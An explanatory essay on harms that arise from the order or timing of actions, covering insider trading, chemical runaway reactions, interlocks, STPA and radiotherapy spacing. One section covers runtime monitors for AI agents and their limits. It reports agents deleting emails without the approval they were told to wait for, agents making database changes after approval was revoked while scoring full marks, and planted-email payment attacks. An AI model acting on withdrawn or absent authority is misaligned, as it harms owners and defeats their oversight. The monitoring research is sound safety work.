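# When the Order and Timing of Actions, Not the Actions Themselves, Make Them Dangerous

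## What it means for order or timing to be the danger

Some sets of actions are harmless in one order, or at one pace, and harmful in another. In insider trading, for example, the harm depends on whether a share purchase comes before or after a company's announcement. An employee who buys shares after the company publishes good news has done nothing wrong, but one who knows the news and buys the same number of shares before the company publishes it has broken the law in both the United States and Europe.

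One example is *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. On 12 November 1963, Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company, finished a test hole near Timmins, Ontario. The core held copper and zinc over some 600 feet, and the company kept the find quiet while it bought the surrounding land. Its shares then sold for about $18. Over the following months, several employees who knew about the core bought shares. The company announced the discovery on 16 April 1964. The share price closed above $36 that day and had passed $58 a month later. The court held that anyone who knew the drilling results had to disclose them or stay out of the market, so all of those purchases were unlawful. The employees could have lawfully placed the same orders once investors at large had the news.

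One director, Coates, bought after company officials had read the statement to reporters but before it appeared on the Dow Jones ticker, which reached far more investors. The reading lasted from 10:00 until 10:10 or 10:15 that morning. Coates telephoned his broker shortly before 10:20 to order 2,000 shares, and the ticker did not carry the news until 10:54. The trial judge cleared him. The Second Circuit reversed, reasoning that reading a release aloud only begins the process of informing the public, and that Coates should at least have waited until he could expect the news on the ticker. The same call at noon would probably have been lawful. The outcome therefore depended on the time between the announcement and the purchase as well as their order, and on which event counts as publication.

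A few terms make such cases easier to compare. An event is one recorded action or observation, with its time if the record keeps times. A trace is the sequence of events a system has produced so far. Spacing is the time between one event and the next. The state is everything about a system at one moment that affects what can happen next. In share trading, the relevant state is what the public and the trader each know. *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) defines inside information partly as information the public does not yet have. Under the American Code of Federal Regulations (2012), what matters is whether the trader was aware of the information when buying or selling. A monitor is a mechanism that reads events as they occur and raises an alarm or blocks the next event.

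The contents of a trace limit what a monitor can find. Researchers who build monitors for AI agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools, record different information. In *AutoSpec* (2026), each event includes a timestamp, the action, the tool's output and a snapshot of the state. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, keep the calls, their outputs and the state of the tools. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses a simpler trace of alternating actions and observations, with no clock time. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, examined three public collections of agent runs and found that all three recorded the order of the calls but none had real timestamps. Researchers can use those collections to check whether a step came too early in the sequence, but not whether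 it came an hour too late.

### The reordering test

We can test whether order or timing is the danger by keeping the actions the same, changing only their order or the gaps between them, and seeing whether the outcome changes from safe to harmful. A trace is a list of pairs (a₁, t₁), …, (aₙ, tₙ), each giving an action and its time. A case passes the test if two traces start from the same state and contain the same actions, the same number of times and in the same amounts, but one ends safely and the other ends in harm. Both traces must be possible, which rules out orders that could never happen, such as posting a letter before anyone has written it.

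In insider trading, the order of events determines whether a purchase is legal. A buyer with inside knowledge of price-moving news breaks the law by buying shares before the news is announced, but could lawfully buy the same number of shares afterward.

Poisoning a well is dangerous in itself, so it is not a case where order or timing is the danger. Suppose someone poisons a village well and also mends the fence around it, while the villagers draw water every day. People fall ill whichever the person does first. A warning before anyone drew water would save them, but that is a new action, and it does not make the poisoning acceptable. A monitor can block the poisoning without knowing what happened before it.

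Timing can appear to be the danger when the total amount is. Suppose one gardener gives a seedling a litre of water once a week for four weeks, and it thrives. Another gives a seedling a litre every day for four weeks, and it rots. The second seedling was watered more often, but it also got 28 litres instead of four, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. A fair comparison would give a seedling one litre a day for four days, keeping the total at four litres. If it survives, the amount did the damage.

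Kekatos and colleagues tested a case in which the number of operations stays the same but their spacing changes. They wrote a rule forbidding more than two operations of a device within six hours and ran it in MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against rules about time. The log had three operations at hours 0, 2 and 5, and three more at hours 30, 33 and 40. MonPoly raised one alarm, at hour 5, because the second three operations were spread over ten hours. They also ran what amounts to the reordering test on artificial traces, in which they shuffled events, moved permissions across a time limit and inserted irrelevant steps. MonPoly returned the expected verdict in all 780 cases. They had written those traces to fit the rules, so the perfect score means that the program handles order and time correctly, but it isn't evidence of how the program would perform against real attacks.

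The danger takes five forms. Steps that are safe in one order can do harm in another. Steps in the right order can do harm if the gap between them is too short or too long. Two actors can each follow a correct procedure and still cause harm when the steps of one fall between the steps of the other. Harm can also grow in stages, with each step making the next one possible. Finally, it can be spread over time in steps so small or so far apart that none stands out, though the same steps would draw attention if taken in a single afternoon.

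### Approve, revoke, delete

For example, an AI agent might be tidying a company's files. The owner can approve the deletion of a folder and can revoke that approval, and the agent can delete the folder. The owner's latest instruction is the one that counts. If each of these three actions happens once, there are six possible orders.

| Order | Owner's position when the agent deletes | Result |
|---|---|---|
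| approve, delete, revoke | has approved | safe |
| revoke, approve, delete | has approved | safe |
| approve, revoke, delete | has withdrawn approval | harmful |
| revoke, delete, approve | has refused so far | harmful |
| delete, approve, revoke | has not yet answered | harmful |
| delete, revoke, approve | has not yet answered | harmful |

In both safe orders, the owner's last instruction before the deletion is an approval. A monitor that checks only whether some approval came before the deletion would wrongly allow the sequence "approve, revoke, delete".

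The folder is gone in all six cases, but the outcome for the owner differs. In the first row she has lost something she had agreed to lose, and in the third she has lost something she had decided to keep. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes the same situation in a software release. The owner withdraws the only approval, but the files, their destination and the specification stay the same. Every check on the files passes, and the service sends them out against the owner's policy.

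Santos-Grueiro also measured how often language models do this. On three customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, the test system withdrew the approval just before the agent's first change to the database. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Google's Gemma 4 31B each made the unauthorised change in all three runs. They still received full marks because the benchmark's scorer checks only the final database. When the agents received notice of the revocation before acting, none of those four made the change.

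In a larger study by Santos-Grueiro, an owner changed something midway through each run, such as an approval or a fact on which the approval depended. Each model did 36 runs with no notice of the change and 36 with notice. GPT-5.6 Sol finished without authority in 25 of the runs without notice and 1 of the runs with it. Sonnet did so in 30 and 0, and Gemma in 34 and 10. The study's design explains part of the result without notice, since no tool could have revealed some of the changes to the agent. But GPT-5.6 Sol also continued after 8 of the 14 changes it could have looked up, and Gemma continued after 13 of 14.

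The blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a case outside the laboratory in which an agent deleted emails before getting approval. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, the agent started deleting without waiting, apparently because her instruction was lost when the software compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. This is one anecdote, and the explanation is a guess. Still, the same deletions could have been just what Yue wanted if she had approved them first.

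An obvious remedy is to check the permission again just before each sensitive step. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports a scripted comparison in which this fresh check rejected all 112 operations that rested on outdated authority, while a static check rejected none. The fresh check also let legitimate work finish in all 16 cases where the authority was still good. A working credential is no substitute for this check. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the owner may have revoked the grant behind the credential, or another agent may already have spent the full amount the grant allowed. Even if only the present state of the permission matters, something still has to update that state as events arrive.

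### Judging each action alone

A monitor can raise an alarm in a harmless case (a false alarm), raise no alarm in a harmful case (a missed attack), or raise an alarm late. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which the monitor raises an alarm. Detection delay is the time, or the number of events, between the start of an attack and the alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) focuses on detection delay and defines the monitor's goal as identifying an unsafe sequence as early as possible.

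Kekatos and colleagues took recorded runs of an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from the AgentDojo test collection and replayed them through a monitor with five rules. Each rule requires an approval before some type of risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. The monitor raised an alarm in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). If one run in a thousand were an attack, those rates would produce about 70 true alarms and 29,000 false ones in every 100,000 runs.

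They measured the alarm's timing relative to the harmful step rather than the start of the attack. The alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the attacks, at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. When the alarm came before the call, the median lead was only one call.

The false alarms occur because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so a rule of the form "no deletion without an earlier approval" flags every deletion, regardless of which actions came before it.

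Any monitor that judges each action alone has this problem, however sophisticated it is. An action is two-way if it is harmless in some traces and harmful in others, as "delete" is. The monitor receives only "delete" and nothing about what came before, so it gives the same verdict after an approval as after a revocation. If it allows the action, it misses every harmful deletion, and if it blocks the action, it stops every harmless one. Randomizing the verdict does not help, because a monitor that blocks deletions with probability q stops, on average, the same share q of harmful and harmless deletions.

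Banking tasks in the AgentDojo runs came close to the extreme of always blocking, with alarms in 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. Both thieves and customers want money sent. Kekatos and colleagues compare two runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, list past transactions, and send money. The payment call alone is not enough to tell the runs apart. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the transaction history, while in the other it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of a planted email.

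*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes a monitor of this kind, called "myopic". A small language model scores each message or tool call for suspiciousness from 0 to 1 without seeing the earlier conversation, and the system blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. Changing that threshold changes how many deletions the monitor blocks, but it cannot separate approved deletions from the rest unless the wording of the call happens to indicate whether it was approved.

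The same limit applies where nobody's approval is at issue. In an example from *SafetyDrift*, an agent reads an internal document that contains credentials and then sends an email, and the two permitted steps add up to a leak. Had the agent sent the email first, it could not have carried the credentials. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, ran a live agent that broke a consent rule through a combination of individually permitted steps in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether the actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, and a guard that took the combination into account eliminated the failures. (Their main theorem concerns a different problem, violations that appear only when someone compares two separate runs. Attention to order within one run would not reveal those.)

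Giving a monitor some history does not make it reliable. The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) caught 38 of 40 local violations (95.0%), but only 69 of 80 that accumulated over several steps (86.2%).

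## Wrong order: the same steps in a different sequence

Two operations commute if doing them in either order leaves the same state. If A(s) is the state after doing operation A in state s, then A and B commute in s when B(A(s)) = A(B(s)). Approving a deletion and revoking the approval do not commute, because the agent may delete only if the approval comes last.

Sometimes which order is safe depends on the starting state. Suppose a tank holds at most 120 litres, and a worker has to add 40 litres and drain 40.

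| Litres at start | Order | After first step | After second step | Litres on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | add, drain | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| 60 | drain, add | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| 100 | add, drain | 120 | 80 | 20 |
| 100 | drain, add | 60 | 100 | 0 |

The order makes no difference if the tank starts with 60 litres in it, but if it starts with 100, adding first overfills it. A worker who always starts with the tank half full could add first for years without finding out that this order is wrong.

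Most operations that do not commute are harmless in either order. Order is dangerous only when one sequence leads to a harmful state, either at the end or along the way.

### The Seveso reactor

On Saturday 10 July 1976, a safety disc burst on a reactor at the ICMESA chemical factory in Meda, near Milan. A cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound, escaped and spread over several towns, including Seveso. The factory, owned by the Roche group, made trichlorophenol, which Roche used to make a disinfectant for medicinal soap.

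In the process described in *How the Study of Accident Case Histories Can Prevent Runaway Reaction Accidents* (Gustin, 2001), workers loaded 2,000 kg of tetrachlorobenzene, 1,000 kg of sodium hydroxide (a strong alkali), 3,235 kg of ethylene glycol and 603 kg of xylene into a stirred 10-cubic-metre vessel. At about 170 °C, the alkali replaces one of the four chlorine atoms in the tetrachlorobenzene, forming the sodium salt of trichlorophenol. The reaction also produces water, which the xylene carries out of the vessel as the two boil off together. Adding hydrochloric acid then turns the salt into trichlorophenol.

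The recipe included about a third more alkali than this reaction uses up. The leftover alkali reacts with the glycol to form sodium glycoxide, which breaks down when hot and gives off heat and hydrogen. Such a reaction can run away because the heat it produces rises exponentially with temperature, while the heat a cooling system can remove rises only linearly (European Commission, *MAHBulletin*, 2016).

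After the main reaction, the workers still had to add acid and distil off the solvent. The original patent put the acid first, but the plant's procedure reversed the two steps, according to *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Acid neutralises leftover alkali, so in the patent's order little or no free alkali remains when distillation starts. In the plant's order, alkali and glycol stayed together in the hot vessel throughout the distillation. Hailwood (2016) reports in *Seveso* that ICMESA had also raised the alkali concentration from 17.5% to 31.6%, and that the two changes together lengthened the contact between the alkali and the glycol.

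The factory did not run at weekends, and on that Saturday the shift ended with only 15% of the solvent distilled off. The operating rules allowed the crew to stop either before removing any solvent or after removing all of it and quenching the batch with cold water, but they stopped in between. They left the acid step until Monday, shut off the steam, and turned off the stirrer fifteen minutes later. Gustin explains that they wanted to keep the mixture warm over the weekend so that it would not crystallise. According to *Batch Reactor Toxic Material Release* (Marsh, 2023), nobody turned on the cooling water because the operators thought the reactor would cool by itself.

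The disc burst at 12:37. Gustin reports that the stirrer stopped at 5:00, and Hailwood puts the shutdown at 6:00, so the batch had stood for about six and a half to seven and a half hours. About 2 kg of dioxin escaped in a cloud that contaminated some 1,800 hectares, and the authorities eventually evacuated 736 people. HSE records no deaths from the dioxin, but around 200 people developed chloracne, a skin disease, and farmers and officials slaughtered some 80,000 animals to keep dioxin out of the food chain.

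### How much of it was the order?

The reversal cannot have caused the runaway by itself, because it was the plant's normal procedure and earlier batches had evidently not run away. The pause was new. Italian prosecutors claimed that nobody had ever before left the reactor in this half-distilled state, and Hailwood notes that nobody disputed this. He doesn't say how many earlier batches there were, so each may have carried a small risk of a runaway without one occurring.

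However, the pause was probably dangerous only because the crew had reversed the steps. If they had followed the patent and stopped at the same point in the distillation, the acid would already have neutralised the alkali, which is needed for the breakdown that Gustin describes. This is an inference from the chemistry, since nobody ran that batch. If it is right, Seveso passes the reordering test, but only when both traces include the long wait, because both orders were safe without it.

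The effect of the higher alkali concentration is harder to assess. Gustin thinks the temperature at which the breakdown starts depends on how much glycoxide the mixture contains, so stronger alkali probably made things worse. None of these accounts quantifies the effect.

Researchers also disagree about how the runaway started. In laboratory tests the strong heat release began at about 220 °C, and the batch was well below that when the crew left (Hailwood gives both 158 °C and 185 °C). In 1981 Theofanous proposed that the steam had heated the empty upper part of the vessel to about 300 °C, and that with the stirrer off, heat radiating from those walls warmed a thin layer at the surface of the batch until it reacted. If he was right, stopping the stirrer mattered a great deal. Gustin argues that hot walls weren't necessary, because glycoxide could have been breaking down slowly at 160 or 170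 °C and then sped up by itself after some hours. In both explanations, the most likely cause is alkali left in hot glycol, which the patent's order would have avoided.

A smaller French accident followed the same pattern. ARIA, a French database of industrial accidents, describes a plant that was testing a new protocol for reacting cyanuric chloride with sulphanilic acid. Operators had previously added ice before the cyanuric chloride, but under the new protocol they added a tonne of ice later, just before the soda. A month into testing, the ice valve jammed, and the operators kept stirring the uncooled mixture while they waited for repairs. As far as anyone at the plant knew, this was safe. The reaction ran away and released 107 kg of hydrochloric acid, and a response team later measured 103 °C in the reactor. Under the old protocol, a jammed valve would have held up the batch before the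 cyanuric chloride went in.

Order played a more direct part in an accident at Hoechst's plant in Griesheim, Frankfurt, on 22 February 1993. Operators normally stirred two liquids together, stopped the stirrer to check the level, restarted it, and then pumped in alkali over five hours, slowly enough for the cooling to keep up. That night nobody restarted the stirrer before adding the alkali. The liquids lay in separate layers and reacted poorly. The vessel did not warm up as usual, so the operators heated it. They then switched on the stirrer while more than half of one main ingredient was still unreacted. The reaction ran out of control, and about ten tonnes of the mixture sprayed over the factory and two suburbs.

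Even at Griesheim, the order of the steps was not the only change, because the heating was an extra step. But Gustin calls feeding without stirring the most frequent cause of accidents in processes of this type. He adds that the plant had an alarm for stirrer failure, but probably none to warn that nobody had started the stirrer.

### Interlocks

An interlock is a device or program that blocks a step until specified conditions are met. At Griesheim, an interlock could have kept the alkali valve shut until the stirrer was turning.

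Engineers can enforce the order of steps in two ways. With a permissive condition, a step stays blocked until the equipment is in the right state. For example, the feed valve stays shut until the vessel reaches a certain temperature. With a forced sequence, the controller records completed steps and unlocks step four only after steps one to three. A permissive condition needs no record of past steps, and it often enforces the order anyway, because operators have to run the heater before the vessel gets hot. It doesn't enforce the order if something else can heat the vessel.

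Safeguards that enforce the right order depend on sensors. An aircraft's thrust reversers slow it down after landing but are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until sensors detect that the wheels are bearing weight and spinning. In a handbook on hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a landing on a very wet runway where the wheels skimmed over the water. The pilots did everything in the right order, but the software kept the reversers off and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

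False signals can also trigger a step too early. The Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors on its legs detected the landing. Unfolding the legs made these sensors give false signals, and the software shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas suggest that the written requirements may have left out the false signals because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. Engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor.

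### Two valves, six orders

A simplified reactor has two valves. One lets in a catalyst, which starts a reaction that produces heat. The other lets cooling water through a jacket around the vessel. The catalyst must never flow without the water. Both valves start closed, and an operator opens and closes each valve once, so the four actions have six possible orders.

| Order | When catalyst flows without cooling | Result |
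|---|---|---|
| open water, open catalyst, close catalyst, close water | never | safe |
| open water, open catalyst, close water, close catalyst | at the end | unsafe |
| open water, close water, open catalyst, close catalyst | the whole time | unsafe |
| open catalyst, open water, close catalyst, close water | at the start | unsafe |
| open catalyst, open water, close water, close catalyst | at the start and the end | unsafe |
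| open catalyst, close catalyst, open water, close water | the whole time | unsafe |

Two permissive conditions block all five unsafe orders. The catalyst valve may open only while the water valve is open, and the water valve may close only while the catalyst valve is closed. The interlock needs only the valves' current positions, not their history.

The operator can also walk away after any step of the safe order without leaving catalyst flowing uncooled. In the fourth order, the harm depends on how soon the water follows the catalyst. If the operator always opens the water valve a few seconds after the catalyst valve, perhaps nothing noticeable happens until a jammed valve or the end of a shift delays the water for hours. Something similar went wrong at Seveso and at the French plant.

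A real reactor would need more than these two conditions. Catalyst already in the vessel keeps reacting after the catalyst valve closes, so the water has to keep running for a while. The interlock as described would let the operator turn the water off immediately. An open water valve also doesn't prove that water is flowing, because the pipe may be blocked. Engineers could measure the flow instead, if the flow meter is reliable.

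### The bypassed interlocks at Institute

Bayer CropScience made the insecticide methomyl at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. The process left waste solvent with methomyl dissolved in it, and operators destroyed the methomyl by heating it in a 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down, and it breaks down faster the hotter and more concentrated it is.

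The start-up procedure therefore had a strict order, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011). Operators had to fill the vessel about 30% full with clean solvent, start the circulation pump, heat the solvent to its operating temperature of about 135 °C, and only then add the waste. The hot solvent diluted the methomyl, broke it down as it entered and absorbed the heat this released. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut unless the vessel was hot enough, its pressure was low enough and the liquid was circulating.

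On 28 August 2008, while restarting the unit after a long shutdown, the crew reversed this order. At about 4 a.m., an operator opened the feed valve by hand and began feeding waste into the nearly empty, unheated vessel. Hot solvent went in afterwards, and the pump started only at 6:14 that evening. The temperature began to climb steadily at 6:38. The pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25, and the vessel exploded at 10:33. Two workers died and eight other people were injured. The county's emergency director advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

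The interlocks would have stopped the feed at 4 a.m., but operators had bypassed the one for temperature, and programmers had left the one for circulation switched off. Operators had long been in the habit of bypassing the temperature interlock. Several told investigators that the heater could bring the solvent only to about 130 °C, so the interlock blocked starts that they considered safe. Some got round it by opening the valve five or ten degrees early and letting the methomyl supply the missing heat. This worked when the vessel was full of hot solvent. But the bypass removed the temperature requirement entirely instead of lowering it by ten degrees, so the interlock no longer protected against feeding a cold vessel that held no solvent.

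Managers knew of the practice, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011). Supervisors commonly left themselves logged in, so that operators could switch off troublesome safeguards without asking. The team that carried out the company's 2005 hazard study noted that operators could make unauthorised changes to the control program and alter alarm settings, but did not recommend tightening that access. The team assumed that operators followed the written steps and that the interlocks stayed on.

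The instruments also misled the crew. The operator at the controls saw the temperature rise much as in a normal start and concluded that the heater was working. The recorded data even showed steam flowing to it. Investigators later found the steam valve closed, so all the heat was coming from methomyl and a related chemical breaking down. About ten minutes before the explosion, the vessel reached 141 °C, hot enough to satisfy a minimum-temperature interlock.

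The wrong order was one of several problems that day. Faults earlier in the process had left the waste with up to 40% methomyl instead of the usual level of about 22%, and the crew had not reviewed the laboratory results that would have warned them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the existing protections were inadequate and called the two bypassed interlocks the most important of them. With waste this strong, the right order alone might not have prevented the accident.

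People can also release an interlock too early. Hailwood reports that during an emergency shutdown at a Mitsui plant in Japan in April 2012, an interlock kept nitrogen flowing into a reactor with the stirrer still running. After about 70 minutes the temperature had not dropped, so the crew released the interlock to return to the ordinary cooling water. This also cut off the nitrogen and stopped the stirrer. Without stirring, the upper layer of liquid, which had no cooling coil, slowly heated up. The reactor burst more than an hour and a half later, killing one person and injuring 21.

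### Looking for dangerous orders in advance

The European Commission's bulletin lists "procedure steps out of order" among 29 standard ways in which chemical upsets begin. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method for working out which steps are dangerous, and in which orders.

Analysts using STPA first name the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damage to the plant. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and go through each command to find the circumstances that would make it unsafe. Finally they ask how those circumstances could come about, for example through a faulty sensor or a mistaken belief. In *Introduction to STPA*, Thomas (2020) gives four types of unsafe control action and a form of requirement for each.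 The examples here use the two-valve reactor.

| Type | Example | Form of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | the operator never opens the water valve, although catalyst is flowing | give the command when D holds |
| Provided | the operator opens the catalyst valve while the water is off | do not give the command when E holds |
| Too early, too late, out of order | the operator opens the water valve after the catalyst valve | give the command within F seconds of G |
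| Stopped too soon, applied too long | the operator turns off the water while the catalyst is still reacting | stop the command within H seconds of J |

The types overlap. Opening the catalyst valve before the water valve fits both the second and third types, and finding it twice does no harm. The requirement for the third type covers timing, so a rule about order alone would need a form such as "give the command only after G". Three of the types occurred in one morning at Seveso, where the crew never turned on the cooling water, put off adding the acid for too long and stopped the stirrer too soon.

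One objection is that analysts cannot consider every order. Ten valves that each open and close once can be operated in about 2.4 quadrillion different orders. The written procedure at Institute was more than 1,000 pages long, and about 400 of them contained detailed operating steps.

With STPA, analysts start from the hazards, so they do not have to list the orders. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards for a whole system, and the analyst rewrites each one as a constraint. "Catalyst flows without cooling" becomes "catalyst must not flow without cooling". For each command, the analyst asks in which states it would be dangerous, once for each of four types of unsafe action. Ten valves have twenty commands, which makes eighty questions. A single answer can rule out a very large number of orders, just as two conditions ruled out five of the six orders for the reactor.

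This is a good reply as far as counting goes. Leveson and Thomas also write that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more. They are proponents of the method, and they refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops for details.

However, analysts can ask the right question and still lack the information to answer it. At ICMESA, it would have been easy to ask what would happen if someone stopped the stirrer halfway through the distillation, but answering required tests of how the hot mixture behaved over many hours. According to HSE, the company knew about the main heat-producing reaction, but studies showed that weaker ones could also start a runaway. Analysts can also answer wrongly if they assume that operators will behave as expected, which Leveson and Thomas warn against. Bayer's team made that assumption in 2005 when it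 relied on an interlock that some operators habitually switched off.

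## Wrong spacing: too soon, too late or too close together

Seveso combined a wrong order with a long wait. Spacing can also be dangerous by itself. This is clearest when the steps are identical, as with repeated doses of one drug, because their order can't be wrong but their spacing can.

The gap between steps can matter because the system needs time to recover from one step before the next, because material builds up when steps add it faster than the system can absorb it, or because two machines run in cycles and a step is safe only when the cycles line up. Waiting longer usually helps with recovery and build-up, but with cycles, even a slightly longer wait can make a safe step harmful.

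### Recovery: two doses of radiation in a day

Radiotherapy kills cancer cells with radiation, but it also damages the healthy tissue around the tumour. Doctors therefore split the treatment into small doses called fractions, often one every weekday for several weeks, so that healthy cells can repair much of the damage between them. Doctors measure the dose in gray (Gy), a unit of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue.

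The total in gray is a poor guide to the harm, because one large fraction does more damage than two small ones that add up to the same dose. Physicists correct for this with the biologically effective dose. For n identical fractions of d gray each, with full repair between them, it is

nd(1 + d/(α/β))

The ratio α/β is a property of the tissue, also measured in gray, and a low value means the tissue is especially sensitive to large fractions. The usual values are 3 for healthy tissue that shows damage late and 10 for tumours. Thirty fractions of 2 Gy therefore give the healthy tissue 30 × 2 × (1 + 2/3) = 100. The same calculation appears in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Management of unscheduled radiotherapy treatment interruptions*, a draft of new guidance for British hospitals.

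If two fractions fall on the same day, the second arrives before the tissue has finished repairing the damage from the first. Let θ be the share of that damage still unrepaired. The formula becomes

nd(1 + (1+θ)d/(α/β))

*Compensation for radiotherapy treatment interruptions due to a cyberattack* (O'Shea, Coleman and colleagues, 2022) uses the same correction, with h in place of θ.

The extra term accounts for damage left over from an earlier fraction. In the standard model, a fraction of size d has an effect αd + βd², where the squared part represents injuries that kill a cell only in combination. Two fractions far apart have twice that effect, 2αd + 2βd². If a share θ of the first fraction's damage is still present when the second arrives, old and new injuries can also combine, which adds 2θβd². (*Radiobiological Meta-Analysis of the Response of Prostate Cancer to High-Dose-Rate Brachytherapy*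 gives the general version, for any number of fractions at any spacing.) Dividing the sum by α gives 2d(1 + (1+θ)d/(α/β)) for the pair, and n/2 such pairs give the formula above.

The share of damage left unrepaired halves with every repair half-time. In the table, 30 fractions of 2 Gy come in 15 pairs, and only the gap within each pair changes.

| Gap within each pair | Share unrepaired (θ) | Biologically effective dose | Same harm as this many well-spaced fractions |
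|---|---|---|---|
| long enough for full repair | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| three half-times | 0.125 | 105 | 31.5 |
| two half-times | 0.25 | 110 | 33 |
| one half-time | 0.5 | 120 | 36 |
| none | 1 | 140 | 42 |

The last row is a check on the formula. Two fractions of 2 Gy with no gap are the same as one fraction of 4 Gy, and the simple formula for 15 fractions of 4 Gy also gives 140.

Shorter gaps also increase the damage to the tumour, but by less than the damage to healthy tissue, so crowding the fractions together is a poor trade-off for the patient. With α/β at 10, the tumour's figure rises from 72 with full repair to 78 with a gap of one half-time, an increase of 8%, compared with 20% for healthy tissue.

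The Royal College of Radiologists' *The timely delivery of radical radiotherapy* (2019) sets a minimum of six hours between two treatments on the same day. Whether six hours is enough depends on the half-time. O'Shea and colleagues assumed a half-time of two hours, so a six-hour gap lasts three half-times and gives a dose of 105. But *Dosimetric evaluation of incorporating the revised V4.0 calibration protocol* cites half-times of 3.8 hours for fibrosis (scarring under the skin) and 4.4 hours for telangiectasia (widened blood vessels in the skin), both measured in patients. With those half-times, a six-hour gap gives about 113 and 116.

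The draft guidance acknowledges that some healthy tissue is still repairing itself after six hours, and it advises caution with twice-daily treatment near the brain and spinal cord. A few days of twice-daily treatment probably do little harm. In one patient's plan, O'Shea and colleagues found that four such days raised the near-maximum dose to the spinal cord from 28.6 to 29.1 Gy, though that result depends on the two-hour repair half-time.

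Evidence from patients is also consistent with the formula. Fu, Pajak and colleagues (1995), in *Late effects of hyperfractionated radiotherapy for advanced head and neck cancer*, followed up a trial in which patients received two fractions a day. Among 479 patients, they found that a gap of 4.5 hours or less between fractions was the only independent predictor of severe late damage. The trial randomised patients to different total doses but not to different gaps. Hospitals that used short gaps may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison of gaps would be.

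### The tumour recovers too

Long gaps between radiotherapy fractions are dangerous because tumour cells multiply during them. In fast-growing tumours, this growth speeds up after about four weeks of treatment. To account for this, O'Shea and colleagues subtract K(T − T_delay) from the tumour's biologically effective dose, where T is the length of the whole course in days. For fast-growing tumours, they set K to 0.9 Gy a day and T_delay to 28 days.

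They tested the calculation on patients whose treatment stopped in May 2021, when a cyberattack on Ireland's public health service shut down radiotherapy for up to 12 days. One patient with cancer of the larynx had received 31 of 35 fractions by day 46. If the remaining four had followed by day 59 with no other change, they would have added 9.6 to the tumour's dose, while 13 more days of growth took away 11.7. The tumour would have ended the course with a lower effective dose than it had before the interruption. (The four fractions would still have been worth giving, since the tumour would have grown without them.)

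K and T_delay vary between patients, and nobody can ethically run a trial that deliberately interrupts treatment, so the Royal College of Radiologists relies on comparisons of patients who did and didn't have interruptions, and on models fitted to such data. By those models, one missed day can lower the chance of controlling some tumours by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points if the hospital doesn't compensate for it. For patients with fast-growing tumours, the 2019 guidance allows a course to run no more than two days over schedule.

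The draft guidance also describes a trial in which the treatments differed mainly in pace. Patients with small-cell lung cancer received 45 Gy in total, either in 30 fractions over three weeks, two a day, or in 25 fractions over five weeks. Median survival was four months longer in the three-week group, though that group's fractions were also smaller.

Hospitals therefore have to avoid gaps that are too short and gaps that are too long, and fixing one can cause the other. Suppose a patient on a seven-week course of 35 fractions misses the whole third week. When treatment resumes, 25 fractions remain, but there are only 20 weekdays left to give them. The draft guidance suggests treating on five of the six remaining weekend days, or giving two fractions on five weekdays. The doubled days should not be consecutive, and the two fractions must be at least six hours apart. Fridays are a good choice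 because the tissue then has the weekend to finish repairing itself.

The gap between two radiotherapy doses on the same day involves a compromise. In a computer simulation, *Radiobiological modeling of interplay between accelerated repopulation and altered fractionation schedules* found that a six-hour gap controlled tumours better than an eight-hour gap, although eight hours might be safer for healthy tissue.

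### Weekly tablets taken daily

Methotrexate is a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, psoriasis and some cancers. It blocks the action of folic acid, which dividing cells need, so an overdose damages tissues that renew themselves quickly, such as the bone marrow and the lining of the mouth. Patients with arthritis or psoriasis normally take a low dose once a week. Few other tablets are taken weekly, and some patients mistakenly take the weekly dose every day.

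*Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* describes a patient who took 15 mg of methotrexate a day for five days. A 15 mg dose is standard once a week and rarely causes trouble, but taking it five days in a row caused mouth sores and skin blisters. The same 75 mg taken as five weekly doses would have been ordinary treatment, so the case passes the reordering test. When a patient takes the weekly dose daily for a whole month, the total is also too high.

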